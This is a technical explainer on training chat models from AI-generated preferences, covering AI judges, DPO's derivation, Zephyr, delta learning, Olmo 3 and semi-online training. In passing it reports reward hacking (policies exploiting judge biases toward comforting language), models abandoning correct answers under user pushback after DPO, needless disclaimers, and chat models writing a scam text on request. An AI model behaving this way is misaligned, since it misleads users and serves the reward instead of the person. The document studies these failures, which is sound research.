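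Longer written instructions barely changed the AI judge's agreement on helpfulness, which was 67.8 percent with a simple question about which reply was better and 67.6 percent with detailed guidance of the kind given to human raters. With the simple question, asking the judge to reason first raised agreement to 69.1 percent, while adding worked examples lowered it. A capable model apparently already understands fairly well what "helpful" means. Written principles seem more likely to matter when a developer wants behaviour that differs from the usual idea of helpfulness, such as asking a question instead of giving an answer.

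### Scoring without a reward model

Lee and colleagues also removed the reward model. In this variant, direct RLAIF, a language model rates every new reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The researchers took the probability it gave to each score and calculated the average:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

If the judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the score is 7.5. The researchers then rescaled scores to run from −1 to 1, so 7.5 becomes about 0.44.

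People preferred the resulting dialogue model to the SFT model 66 percent of the time. The judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the model improved by learning from its own ratings. On summaries, when both methods used equally small judges, people preferred direct scoring to the usual reward model 60 percent of the time. One likely reason is that a general-purpose judge, unlike a reward model, does not become outdated as the policy changes.

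Direct scoring runs the judge on every reply the policy generates, so Lee and colleagues used their smallest model as the judge to limit the computation. With a reward model, the judge labels each pair only once, so developers can use a large, very capable one.

Constitutional AI still requires sampling and reinforcement learning. Its reinforcement learning runs used about 965,000 additional prompts, all generated by a model. But developers no longer have to hire and schedule people or wait for their labels, so they could retrain the reward model on fresh replies as often as their computers allow. Bai and colleagues proposed doing this, but they also warned that people would see less of a model's behaviour before its release.

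### Biases of AI judges

The order in which an AI judge sees two responses affects which one it prefers. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries twice, swapping the order, and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. PaLM 2 Large did so for 18 percent of pairs, nearly always choosing the first summary. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56 percent, nearly always choosing the second. Averaging the results from both orders cancels the bias but can leave only a weak preference. If a judge gives reply A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, the average is 0.55, which barely favours A.

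Length bias is a weaker objection to AI feedback in particular, because in this comparison AI feedback rewarded padding about as much as human feedback did. Summaries averaged 132 characters after SFT, 161 after human feedback and 164 after AI feedback. Adjusting for length lowered the win rate of both trained models by 12 percentage points.

Model judges also tend to rate their own writing more highly. Lambert notes that several studies have found this, and that some developers have built models just for judging in response, though few published training recipes use them. Even when both replies come from the same policy, the judge can favour the one closer to its own style, and the policy will then drift towards that style.

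Reinforcement learning can make a modest bias much worse. Liu and colleagues explain this by separating what the reward model measures from what the developer wants. Written as a sum, the learned reward $\hat r$ is the true value $u$ plus an error $e$:

$$\hat r(x,y) = u(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

Suppose a plain refusal with an explanation is worth 1.0, and the reward model correctly scores it at 1.0. Adding a line of comfort lowers the reply's true value to 0.8, but the judge is biased towards comforting language, so the reward model overrates the reply by 0.4 and scores it at 1.2. Training will then favour the added line. Even if the reward model is accurate on average, training pushes the policy towards replies that the reward model overrates.

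When Bai and colleagues trained their Constitutional AI model for too long, it became harsh with some users and answered most hostile prompts with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were valued exactly as they were. One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, which reduces the influence of each model's individual errors. But if all of them learned from the same AI judge, they will share its bias towards comforting language.

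The stock phrases are also the best evidence here that the model's replies became less varied. Human feedback reduces variety too, and the phrases do not show that AI feedback reduces it more. Bai and colleagues thought that using more principles made the rewrites more varied, but they did not measure this. Using more principles had no clear effect on harmlessness scores.

### When the principles leave a case open

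Some of Anthropic's principles conflict. Under one, the judge should choose a reply unlikely to offend a socially aware audience, while under others it should avoid replies that sound preachy or condemning. Choosing a principle at random for each comparison leaves this conflict in the labels used to train the reward model, much as using labellers with different tastes would. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group of people should revise them.

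The constitution also has no principle about when to ask the user a question. The model trained with AI feedback no longer refused the career question. It recommended any career the woman was passionate about, mentioned several fields, and added that flexibility and opportunities for advancement were important. Google's LaMDA had answered the same question by asking what she enjoyed doing, but the constitution gave the judge no reason to prefer that approach.

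One of the hand-written examples that Bai and colleagues gave their feedback model favours asking a specific question. A parent says that their daughter has been in a fight at school and is hiding in her room. One reply offers vague reassurance and asks to hear more, while the other asks how old the daughter is. The second is rated better because the right advice depends on her age. A developer could write a principle that favours such questions, but the feedback model would still compare replies for only one turn at a time. The researchers expected their method to work for tone, style and personality as well, but they tested it only on harmlessness. Anthropic has kept using the method and has replaced the short list of principles with a much longer constitution for Claude.

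### Adding some human labels back

If a model judge is right about most pairs, people could concentrate on the rest. Simply pooling human and model labels does not seem to help. When Lee and colleagues did this for summaries, the resulting model beat the SFT model 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent using human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to choose which pairs people should label. They had GPT-4o label Anthropic's comparison data and trained the reward model on those labels. If the reward model scored the chosen reply far above the rejected one, the label fitted the general pattern and was probably right. If it scored the rejected reply higher, the label was probably wrong. The researchers reversed the labels with the strongest disagreement, took human labels for the next most doubtful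 group, and left out others that were uncertain. They then trained a new reward model, counting each human label four times, and repeated the process.

Having humans label 6 percent of the data (fewer than 10,000 pairs) raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. The researchers then relabelled the whole dataset with this reward model and used DPO to train a chat model on the new labels. The table compares this chat model with models trained on other labels.

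| Labels used in training | Win rate over SFT (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o, with 6 percent from people, chosen at random | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o, with 6 percent from people, chosen by RLTHF | 58.1 |
| All from people, after correction | 55.7 |
| All from people, as published | 51.0 |

A small number of well-chosen human labels did better than a complete set. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge because a GPT model might have favoured training based on its own labels.

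The experiment only simulated the saving, however, because nobody labelled anything new. Xu and colleagues thought that many of the published labels were wrong, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the 25 percent that the model disagreed with. They then used the corrected labels in place of new human annotations. A developer starting without labels would have no complete set from which to train such a model, and its annotators would make mistakes. The researchers reply that annotators with less to label would make fewer mistakes, which is plausible but untested.

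AI feedback did better against the published human labels than in the headline result. With about 4,000 test conversations, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, so GPT-4o's labels did about as well as these uncorrected human ones, which fits with the tie Lee and colleagues found. Training on either set of labels improved little on SFT here, perhaps because DPO used fixed replies while Lee and colleagues generated new ones, though the models and judges also differed.

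Targeting did matter. In a similar test with a cheaper labeller, GPT-4o mini, accuracy stayed at about 75 percent after five rounds without human labels but rose to 87.7 percent after five rounds with them. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human data eventually. NVIDIA, for example, has used both. Liu and colleagues also cite 2026 work that establishes mathematical conditions under which a limited amount of good human data can correct a large set of biased AI labels.

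### A checklist for each prompt

Since late 2024, developers have increasingly given the model judge a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric's ten items include hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and looser principles, such as leaving out unnecessary detail. A language model usually writes the rubric, sometimes starting from a general one for the subject. The judge then checks each reply against it during reinforcement learning.

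Rubrics partly address the objection to general principles, because someone has already worked out what each principle means for the prompt. They also make the reward easier to inspect than a single preference. Lambert describes clear gains from training with rubrics in areas such as scientific reasoning and factuality, but those results do not show that rubrics teach a model when to ask, acknowledge or repair.

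The method could in principle cover such norms. A rubric for the wedding request might give 5 points for finding out whether the message is for a card or a speech, 4 for not inventing facts about the couple and 2 for warmth, and subtract 2 for offering several versions unasked. A friendly question about which it is would score all 11 points, while the four-minute speech, which had three openings and an invented camping trip, would score 0.

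To write that rubric, though, a model has to detect that the request is unclear, which the policy failed to do. If it treats the request as one for a speech, its rubric will include items such as a toast and a strong opening, and every reply based on the same assumption will score well. The museum rubric is built on this kind of assumption. Its hard rules describe a finished list, so a clarifying question would fail at least three of the four. That does no harm when the request is as clear as the curator's, but a rubric written the same way for an unclear request would penalise the clarifying question that was needed.

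## Zephyr: a chat model trained on a fixed set of AI-ranked answers

Constitutional AI replaced some of the human judges, but the policy still had to write new replies for a reward model to score. In October 2023, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, trained a chat model without new replies or a reward model. In *Zephyr*, they turned Mistral 7B into an assistant in a few hours, using a public set of dialogues and a public set of replies that GPT-4 had already scored.

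They could do this because Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) five months earlier in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. For a single conversation $x$, the goal is to find

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

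Reinforcement learning approaches the best policy by trial and error, but there is also an exact formula for it. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and substituting $\pi^*$ then gives

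$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with every reply reweighted by its reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the wedding card message scores 0.1 more than the speech, the ratio of the message's probability to the speech's grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

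This formula is no use for generating text, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both replies belong to the same conversation, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen reply becomes

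$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and make the recorded choices as probable as possible, just as a developer would when fitting a reward model. The loss for one preference pair is

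$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

Suppose partway through training the card message has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the speech has a log-ratio of −1, so it is about 0.37 times as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$. The modelled preference for the message is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57 percent, and the loss is $-\log 0.57$, or about 0.55. Both log-ratios were zero at the start of training, so the preference was 50 percent and the loss was 0.69.

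Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by the probability that the policy's implied preference gives to the wrong choice, which is 43 percent in this example. A pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round, with a margin of −0.3, has a weight of 57 percent. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

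DPO training needs two networks, the policy and a frozen reference model, while PPO needs four. The policy generates no text during DPO training. DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy only if the preference labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them to determine the policy. A real dataset covers a tiny share of possible replies, so the two methods can produce different policies.

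Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Anthropic's comparison data, using Pythia, a small open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as the judge. DPO was the only practical method whose replies beat the chosen replies in the dataset, and it did about as well as picking the best of 128 samples with a reward model. This experiment did not directly compare DPO with PPO. The one public PPO model they tried on dialogue did no better than untuned Pythia, probably more because of weaknesses in that model than in PPO. In a direct comparison on summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time.

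### Training Zephyr

Tunstall and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on all of it, the model made capitalisation mistakes and opened replies with disclaimers such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The researchers corrected the capitalisation and filtered out the unhelpful replies, which left about 200,000 dialogues.

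The preference pairs came from *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with replies from four models. GPT-4 had scored every reply on qualities such as following instructions, honesty and helpfulness. A reward model trained on these scores alone predicted human preferences better than earlier open reward models did. For each prompt, Tunstall and colleagues took the reply with the highest average score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, which gave harder and more varied pairs than always taking the worst reply would have.

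They then ran DPO for three passes through the data with $\beta$ set to 0.1. Each training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, or 32 to 64 processor-hours. That figure excludes the cost of the GPT-3.5 dialogues and GPT-4 scores, which other researchers had already paid for and published.

| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
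| Zephyr | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| Mistral's own chat version | 7 billion | 6.84 | – |
| Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not public | 7.94 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | Not public | 8.99 | 95.3 |

These scores are now only of historical interest, but they were surprising in 2023 because a model one-tenth the size of Llama 2 Chat had matched it in conversation without any new human labels. However, GPT-4 graded both tests and had also scored the training data. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour long replies and models trained on its output, and this early version of AlpacaEval did not adjust for length. Zephyr was also much weaker than the commercial models at maths and coding.

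### What each step contributed

The researchers trained Mistral 7B in four ways to separate the effects of SFT and DPO. Each stage in this comparison used a single pass through the data, so the score in the last row is lower than Zephyr's final score.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT on dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT on dialogues, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best replies | 6.19 | 78.5 |
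| SFT on dialogues, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1 |

Without SFT, the model did not learn the format of a conversation. It could answer a riddle correctly and then keep printing the markers that open each speaker's turn. DPO only makes existing replies more or less likely, so a model that doesn't yet stop after answering must first learn to do so from examples.

The second and third rows are more informative. Training the model to copy UltraFeedback's best replies made it worse, but training it to prefer those replies to weaker ones made it better on MT-Bench. One pass of DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error, although Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain as large. The improvement after three passes is clearer.

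The sample conversations show changes in manner as well as accuracy. Asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the SFT model discussed the difficulty of digesting "an adult-sized helicopter", while Zephyr began with "Zero". Asked to roast the user, the SFT model joked about the user's taste in music and burnt chicken. Zephyr was more polite but did not follow the request, instead offering "constructive criticism" on communication and time management. Both models wrote a scam text message on request, though Zephyr added a disclaimer. The researchers did not address safety, and they chose some of these examples to show a contrast between the models.

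When Shaikh and colleagues ran DPO with the same base model and preference dataset as Zephyr, the model got worse at timing its questions and acknowledgements, so higher chat scores did not mean better grounding.

### Known faults of the loss

DPO can make the chosen reply less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so −2 for the chosen reply and −5 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.3, and the same loss, as +2 and −1. In the first case, the chosen reply has become about one-seventh as likely as it was, and the lost probability has gone to replies outside the pair.

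*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Its simplest experiments trained each model on one prompt with single-token replies. When the chosen and rejected tokens were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the chosen one. Displacement can also be harmless, for example if "Is this for a card?" loses probability to an equally good rewording. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected replies also fell sharply on test data, so the effect isn't limited to the training pairs.

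Replies also tend to grow longer, mainly because the model judges and simple rules used to choose the better reply in the training data both tend to favour length. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Olmo 3*, a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Before filtering, the chosen reply was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of their AI-judged pairs. The original loss also contributes because it sums log-ratios over all the tokens in a reply, so long replies can build up a larger margin. A common remedy is to divide each reply's log-ratio by its length.

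The third fault is overfitting. If a dataset records one reply as the winner, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. A margin of 5 gives a loss of about 0.007, and when $\beta$ is 0.1, that margin requires the two log-ratios to differ by 50. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is therefore weaker than it looks. After one pass through the data, Zephyr already ranked almost all of its training pairs correctly. Its chat scores kept improving until the third pass, but when the researchers ran SFT for more than one pass beforehand, longer DPO training made the model worse.

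Ettinger and colleagues found a similar limit on how much data helps. Olmo's AlpacaEval score rose until they had used about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which adding more either did not help or did harm. Maths scores were still rising at that point, so no single number of pairs was best, and the team treated it as a setting to tune.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

DPO needs two replies to the same message, but users of a chat service usually see one and at most give it a thumbs up or down. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a loss that needs only a good or bad label for each reply. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. KTO compares a reply's log-ratio with a reference point based on the policy's overall KL divergence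 from the reference model, and lets developers weight good and bad replies differently. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat DPO, and could still match it with up to 90 percent fewer good examples. Most of this evidence comes from splitting existing preference pairs into separate replies. Ratings from real users may be less reliable, since the users who give them are not a random sample.

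In the same study, neither DPO nor similar methods improved much on SFT for older models of up to 7 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that better base models would gain more from these methods, which fits Zephyr's results with Mistral 7B.

### Tülu 3 and SmolLM3

Later open models were also trained with SFT and then preference training, as Zephyr was, but on more data. The preference pairs for the Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) included replies from both the model in training and other models, so they were partly on-policy. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of the 8-billion-parameter version started with 271,000 prompts, collected replies from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them. It also reports that DPO on the resulting pairs raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a harder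 version of the test with a stronger baseline, from 12.2 to 32.8.

GPT-4o's scores cost about $10,000, or just under 4 cents a prompt. At the prices Lambert gives for human judgements, one comparison per prompt would have cost from $271,000 to more than $2.7 million.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a similar stage for a model with 3 billion parameters that can answer directly or reason at length first. For direct answers, the developers reused Tülu 3's preference data. For reasoning, they made new pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen replies and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. They trained with anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO that was more stable and scored higher in their tests. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of the team's training guide, reports the gain as 15 to 20 percentage points on instruction-following tests.

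For the reasoning pairs, Hugging Face assumed that a model with 32 billion parameters would write better replies than one with 0.6 billion, so it did not use a judge.

### A weak model's replies against a weaker model's

Geng and colleagues had proposed this shortcut and tested its limits. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but replaced the strong models and GPT-4o with two small models from the same family. The larger one wrote all the chosen replies and the smaller one wrote all the rejected replies. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores for the student model, which scored 12.2 before this training.

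| Source of the pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen replies | Student's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 18.7 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 7.2 | 15.8 |
| Tülu 3's original data | Several models | 32.8 |

Data from the best pair of small models gave slightly better results than the original data, both on this test and on average across 11 tests (63.4 against 63.0). Generating the chosen replies and pairing them by model size eliminated the cost of judging, and the computing needed to generate data fell to about 6 percent of the original amount. In the third row, the student improved by learning from replies worse than its own.

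Geng and colleagues' explanation, the delta learning hypothesis, is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two replies even if neither is as good as what it already writes. They tested this by counting the sections with bold headings in a reply. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on replies with three sections lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of sections left it almost unchanged.

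The researchers also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. A vector of weights $\theta$ defines each model, and $\theta^*$ is the vector that makes no mistakes. Training a student $\theta_0$ to prefer the labels of a teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$ moves it, on average, along the line

$$\theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_c - \theta_r)$$

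where the teachers' vectors have length 1 and $\lambda$ grows with training. The stronger teacher lies closer in direction to $\theta^*$, so the difference between the two has a component pointing the right way. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. When there are many dimensions, those errors are mostly unrelated to the student's own, so they do little harm if training stops early enough. For a student that is 80 percent accurate and teachers at 70 and 60 percent, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90 percent of such teacher pairs to help.

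Experiments with language models, which are much more complicated, followed a similar pattern. Geng and colleagues trained students on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate each model's replies from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the two teachers' ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student worse, and in both, the largest model's replies were chosen over those of another strong model. In these runs the student became less likely to produce either reply, so it may have been learning to avoid good replies.

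Size was a fairly good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's reply in 80.5 percent of the pairs it checked.

### Olmo 3 combines both kinds of pair

The Allen Institute used delta learning on a larger scale in Olmo 3, training its chat models on about 260,000 pairs of replies. Roughly half the pairs used Qwen3-32B for the chosen reply and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected one. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 chose between replies from many models.

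At first, the judged pairs did not improve average results across the team's tests, even though better models had replaced the older ones in its pool. Ettinger and colleagues suspected that all the replies were now good, which left little contrast between chosen and rejected. They made sure that each set included replies from weaker models and used the worst reply as the rejected one, instead of picking it at random as Zephyr did. The average then rose from 55.4 to 57.4. The AlpacaEval 2 score hardly changed, from 47.5 to 47.0, so the original pairs had been good enough for chat alone. Combining judged pairs with delta pairs gave the best results, 60.4 on average and 49.8 on AlpacaEval 2.

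Another 10,000 pairs covered multi-turn conversation. In some, a language model extended a single request by writing follow-up messages. In others, it invented related questions or paraphrases as the earlier turns. The chosen and rejected versions differed only in the last reply, so the label clearly referred to that reply. But the user's next message never depended on which reply the assistant gave, so these pairs could not reward the assistant's questions based on the answers they would get.

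To keep replies short, the team dropped chat and multi-turn pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. This lowered scores on maths tests, where longer answers help, but staff who tried the models almost always preferred the shorter replies. The model with shorter replies was also a better starting point for the reinforcement learning that followed. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

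| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The chat gains came from DPO. Reinforcement learning improved maths and coding but reversed some of the chat gains, especially in the larger model.

### Learning the wrong difference

Pairing two models by size also teaches the student every other way in which they differ. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a single irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, could predict which reply was chosen. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's replies and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

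$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its replies and the other in 40 percent, guessing which model wrote a reply from bullet points alone is right 70 percent of the time. More data from the same two models does not lower that accuracy. When many models supply the replies and a judge ranks them, bullet points appear sometimes in the chosen reply and sometimes in the rejected one, so they are less useful for predicting which reply was chosen.

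Curci and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same prompts with different sources of replies. The original data, which used many models and a judge, raised its average score on four tests by 4.80 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the student models they tested. The tests covered maths, truthfulness and following instructions, so the result may not apply to chat scores. It still conflicts with Geng and colleagues' success with single pairs, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

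Sycophancy is a more serious side effect for conversation. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions that they could answer correctly, then had a simulated user object with a message such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave up its correct answer 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after DPO.

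Most of the increase in sycophancy came from the delta pairs. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen replies, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on the delta pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6 percent. Pairs judged by GPT-4.1 had less than half the effect of the full dataset. In Tülu 3, which used only judged pairs, DPO slightly reduced sycophancy, but retraining it on delta pairs more than doubled the rate.

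None of the training pairs showed an assistant abandoning a correct answer. Of about 260,000 examples, only 11 included a user correcting a fact, and in those both replies handled the correction properly. Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through DPO's implied reward. If model $C$ writes every chosen reply and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

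where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to reply $y$. This reward is high for anything that $C$ is more likely to write than $R$, including behaviour that never appears in the data. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates. KTO and five other losses that contrast good with bad replies raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the chosen replies alone raised it less than half as much.

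Filtering out up to 60,000 of the most suspect examples did little to solve the problem, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset. A developer would do better to test the two teachers for sycophancy before generating any pairs, which takes far less work than searching a quarter of a million harmless-looking replies for the cause.

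## Meta's 2025 experiment on fixed and fresh training samples

Other models wrote all of Zephyr's preference data before its training began. As a model learns, such replies become a poorer guide to its current mistakes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, measured how much this matters. They trained the same model several times, varying how often they updated the copy that wrote the training replies.

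### The set-up

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to chat. A copy of the model, the generator, wrote several replies to each of 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, and Athene-RM-8B, an openly available reward model, scored them. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model on the pair with the DPO loss.

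The generator starts as a copy of the model in training and becomes more outdated with each update to that model. The researchers never refreshed it in the offline run and refreshed it after every update in the fully online run. In two "semi-online" runs, they refreshed it every 5 updates in one and every 10 in the other. A full run had 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each. The researchers used 40 H200 graphics processors, 32 for training and 8 for generating replies.

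Even the offline run used Llama's own replies, whereas Zephyr was trained on replies from other models. Zhao and colleagues' survey of post-training classes replies from an earlier version of the same model as off-policy. By that definition, the offline data became off-policy as soon as training started. The difference in results between the offline and online DPO runs therefore measures the effect of out-of-date replies, without the influence of a second model's style.

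The researchers also tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and each reply's reward is its score minus the group's average. Training makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely. Because GRPO compares each reply with the group's average, it does not need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate future reward.

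### What refreshing the generator changed

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder requests. Two models, GPT-4-1106 (an older version of GPT-4) and GPT-4o, judged both tests.

| Training | Generator refreshed | AlpacaEval: GPT-4 / GPT-4o | Arena-Hard: GPT-4 / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 / 32.0 | 21.3 / 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 38.2 |
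| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 81.6 / 61.1 | 59.4 / 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | 78.7 / 58.5 | 60.7 / 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 83.1 / 62.8 | 60.1 / 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 75.2 / 59.1 | 55.0 / 54.3 |

The column headings in the published table are out of order. The order here is based on the error margins, which take a different form for each test, and on a second table in the paper that repeats some of the scores.

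With GPT-4 as the judge, offline DPO nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score, but every run trained on fresh replies scored at least 22 points higher than offline DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO raised the score by 7 points and online DPO raised it by 31.

Refreshing the training samples every 10 updates did about as well as refreshing them at every update on three of the four measures. The 1.5-point difference on AlpacaEval with the GPT-4 judge could easily be due to chance. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that fully online training may be unnecessary, but on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, the model trained with less frequent refreshes scored 7 points lower, well outside the margin of error.

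The chat experiment also leaves a wide range of intervals uncovered between refreshing every 10 updates and never refreshing. The researchers found that refreshing every 100 updates made training too unstable with their settings. That interval worked well in a separate experiment on maths problems, where a program checked the answers. Accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 47.4 percent to 53.7 percent with offline DPO, 58.7 percent with online DPO and 58.9 percent with a refresh every 100 updates.

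It is still unclear whether DPO or GRPO is better. In Meta's experiment, GRPO scored lower than online DPO on three measures and higher on the fourth. But Bhaskar, Ye and Chen got their best overall results from GRPO when they trained models with fresh replies to 7,500 WildChat prompts (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025).

Online training on chat alone improved chat scores but lowered accuracy on the maths test from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. Training on chat and maths prompts together avoided this loss, with 57.3 percent on maths and an AlpacaEval score of 65.6 from GPT-4o. Replies also grew longer when the generator was refreshed, because Athene tends to score longer replies higher. The researchers adjusted the reward scores to account for length when they chose which version of each model to test.

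### Covering what the model now says

A preference pair contains information about two replies and leaves the rest open. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show why this is a problem with an example of three possible replies. Suppose the reference model answers the wedding request with a card message half the time and a speech the other half, and never with a cake recipe. The only training pair prefers the message to the speech. If the policy gives the message probability $a$ and the speech probability $b$, the DPO loss is

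$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

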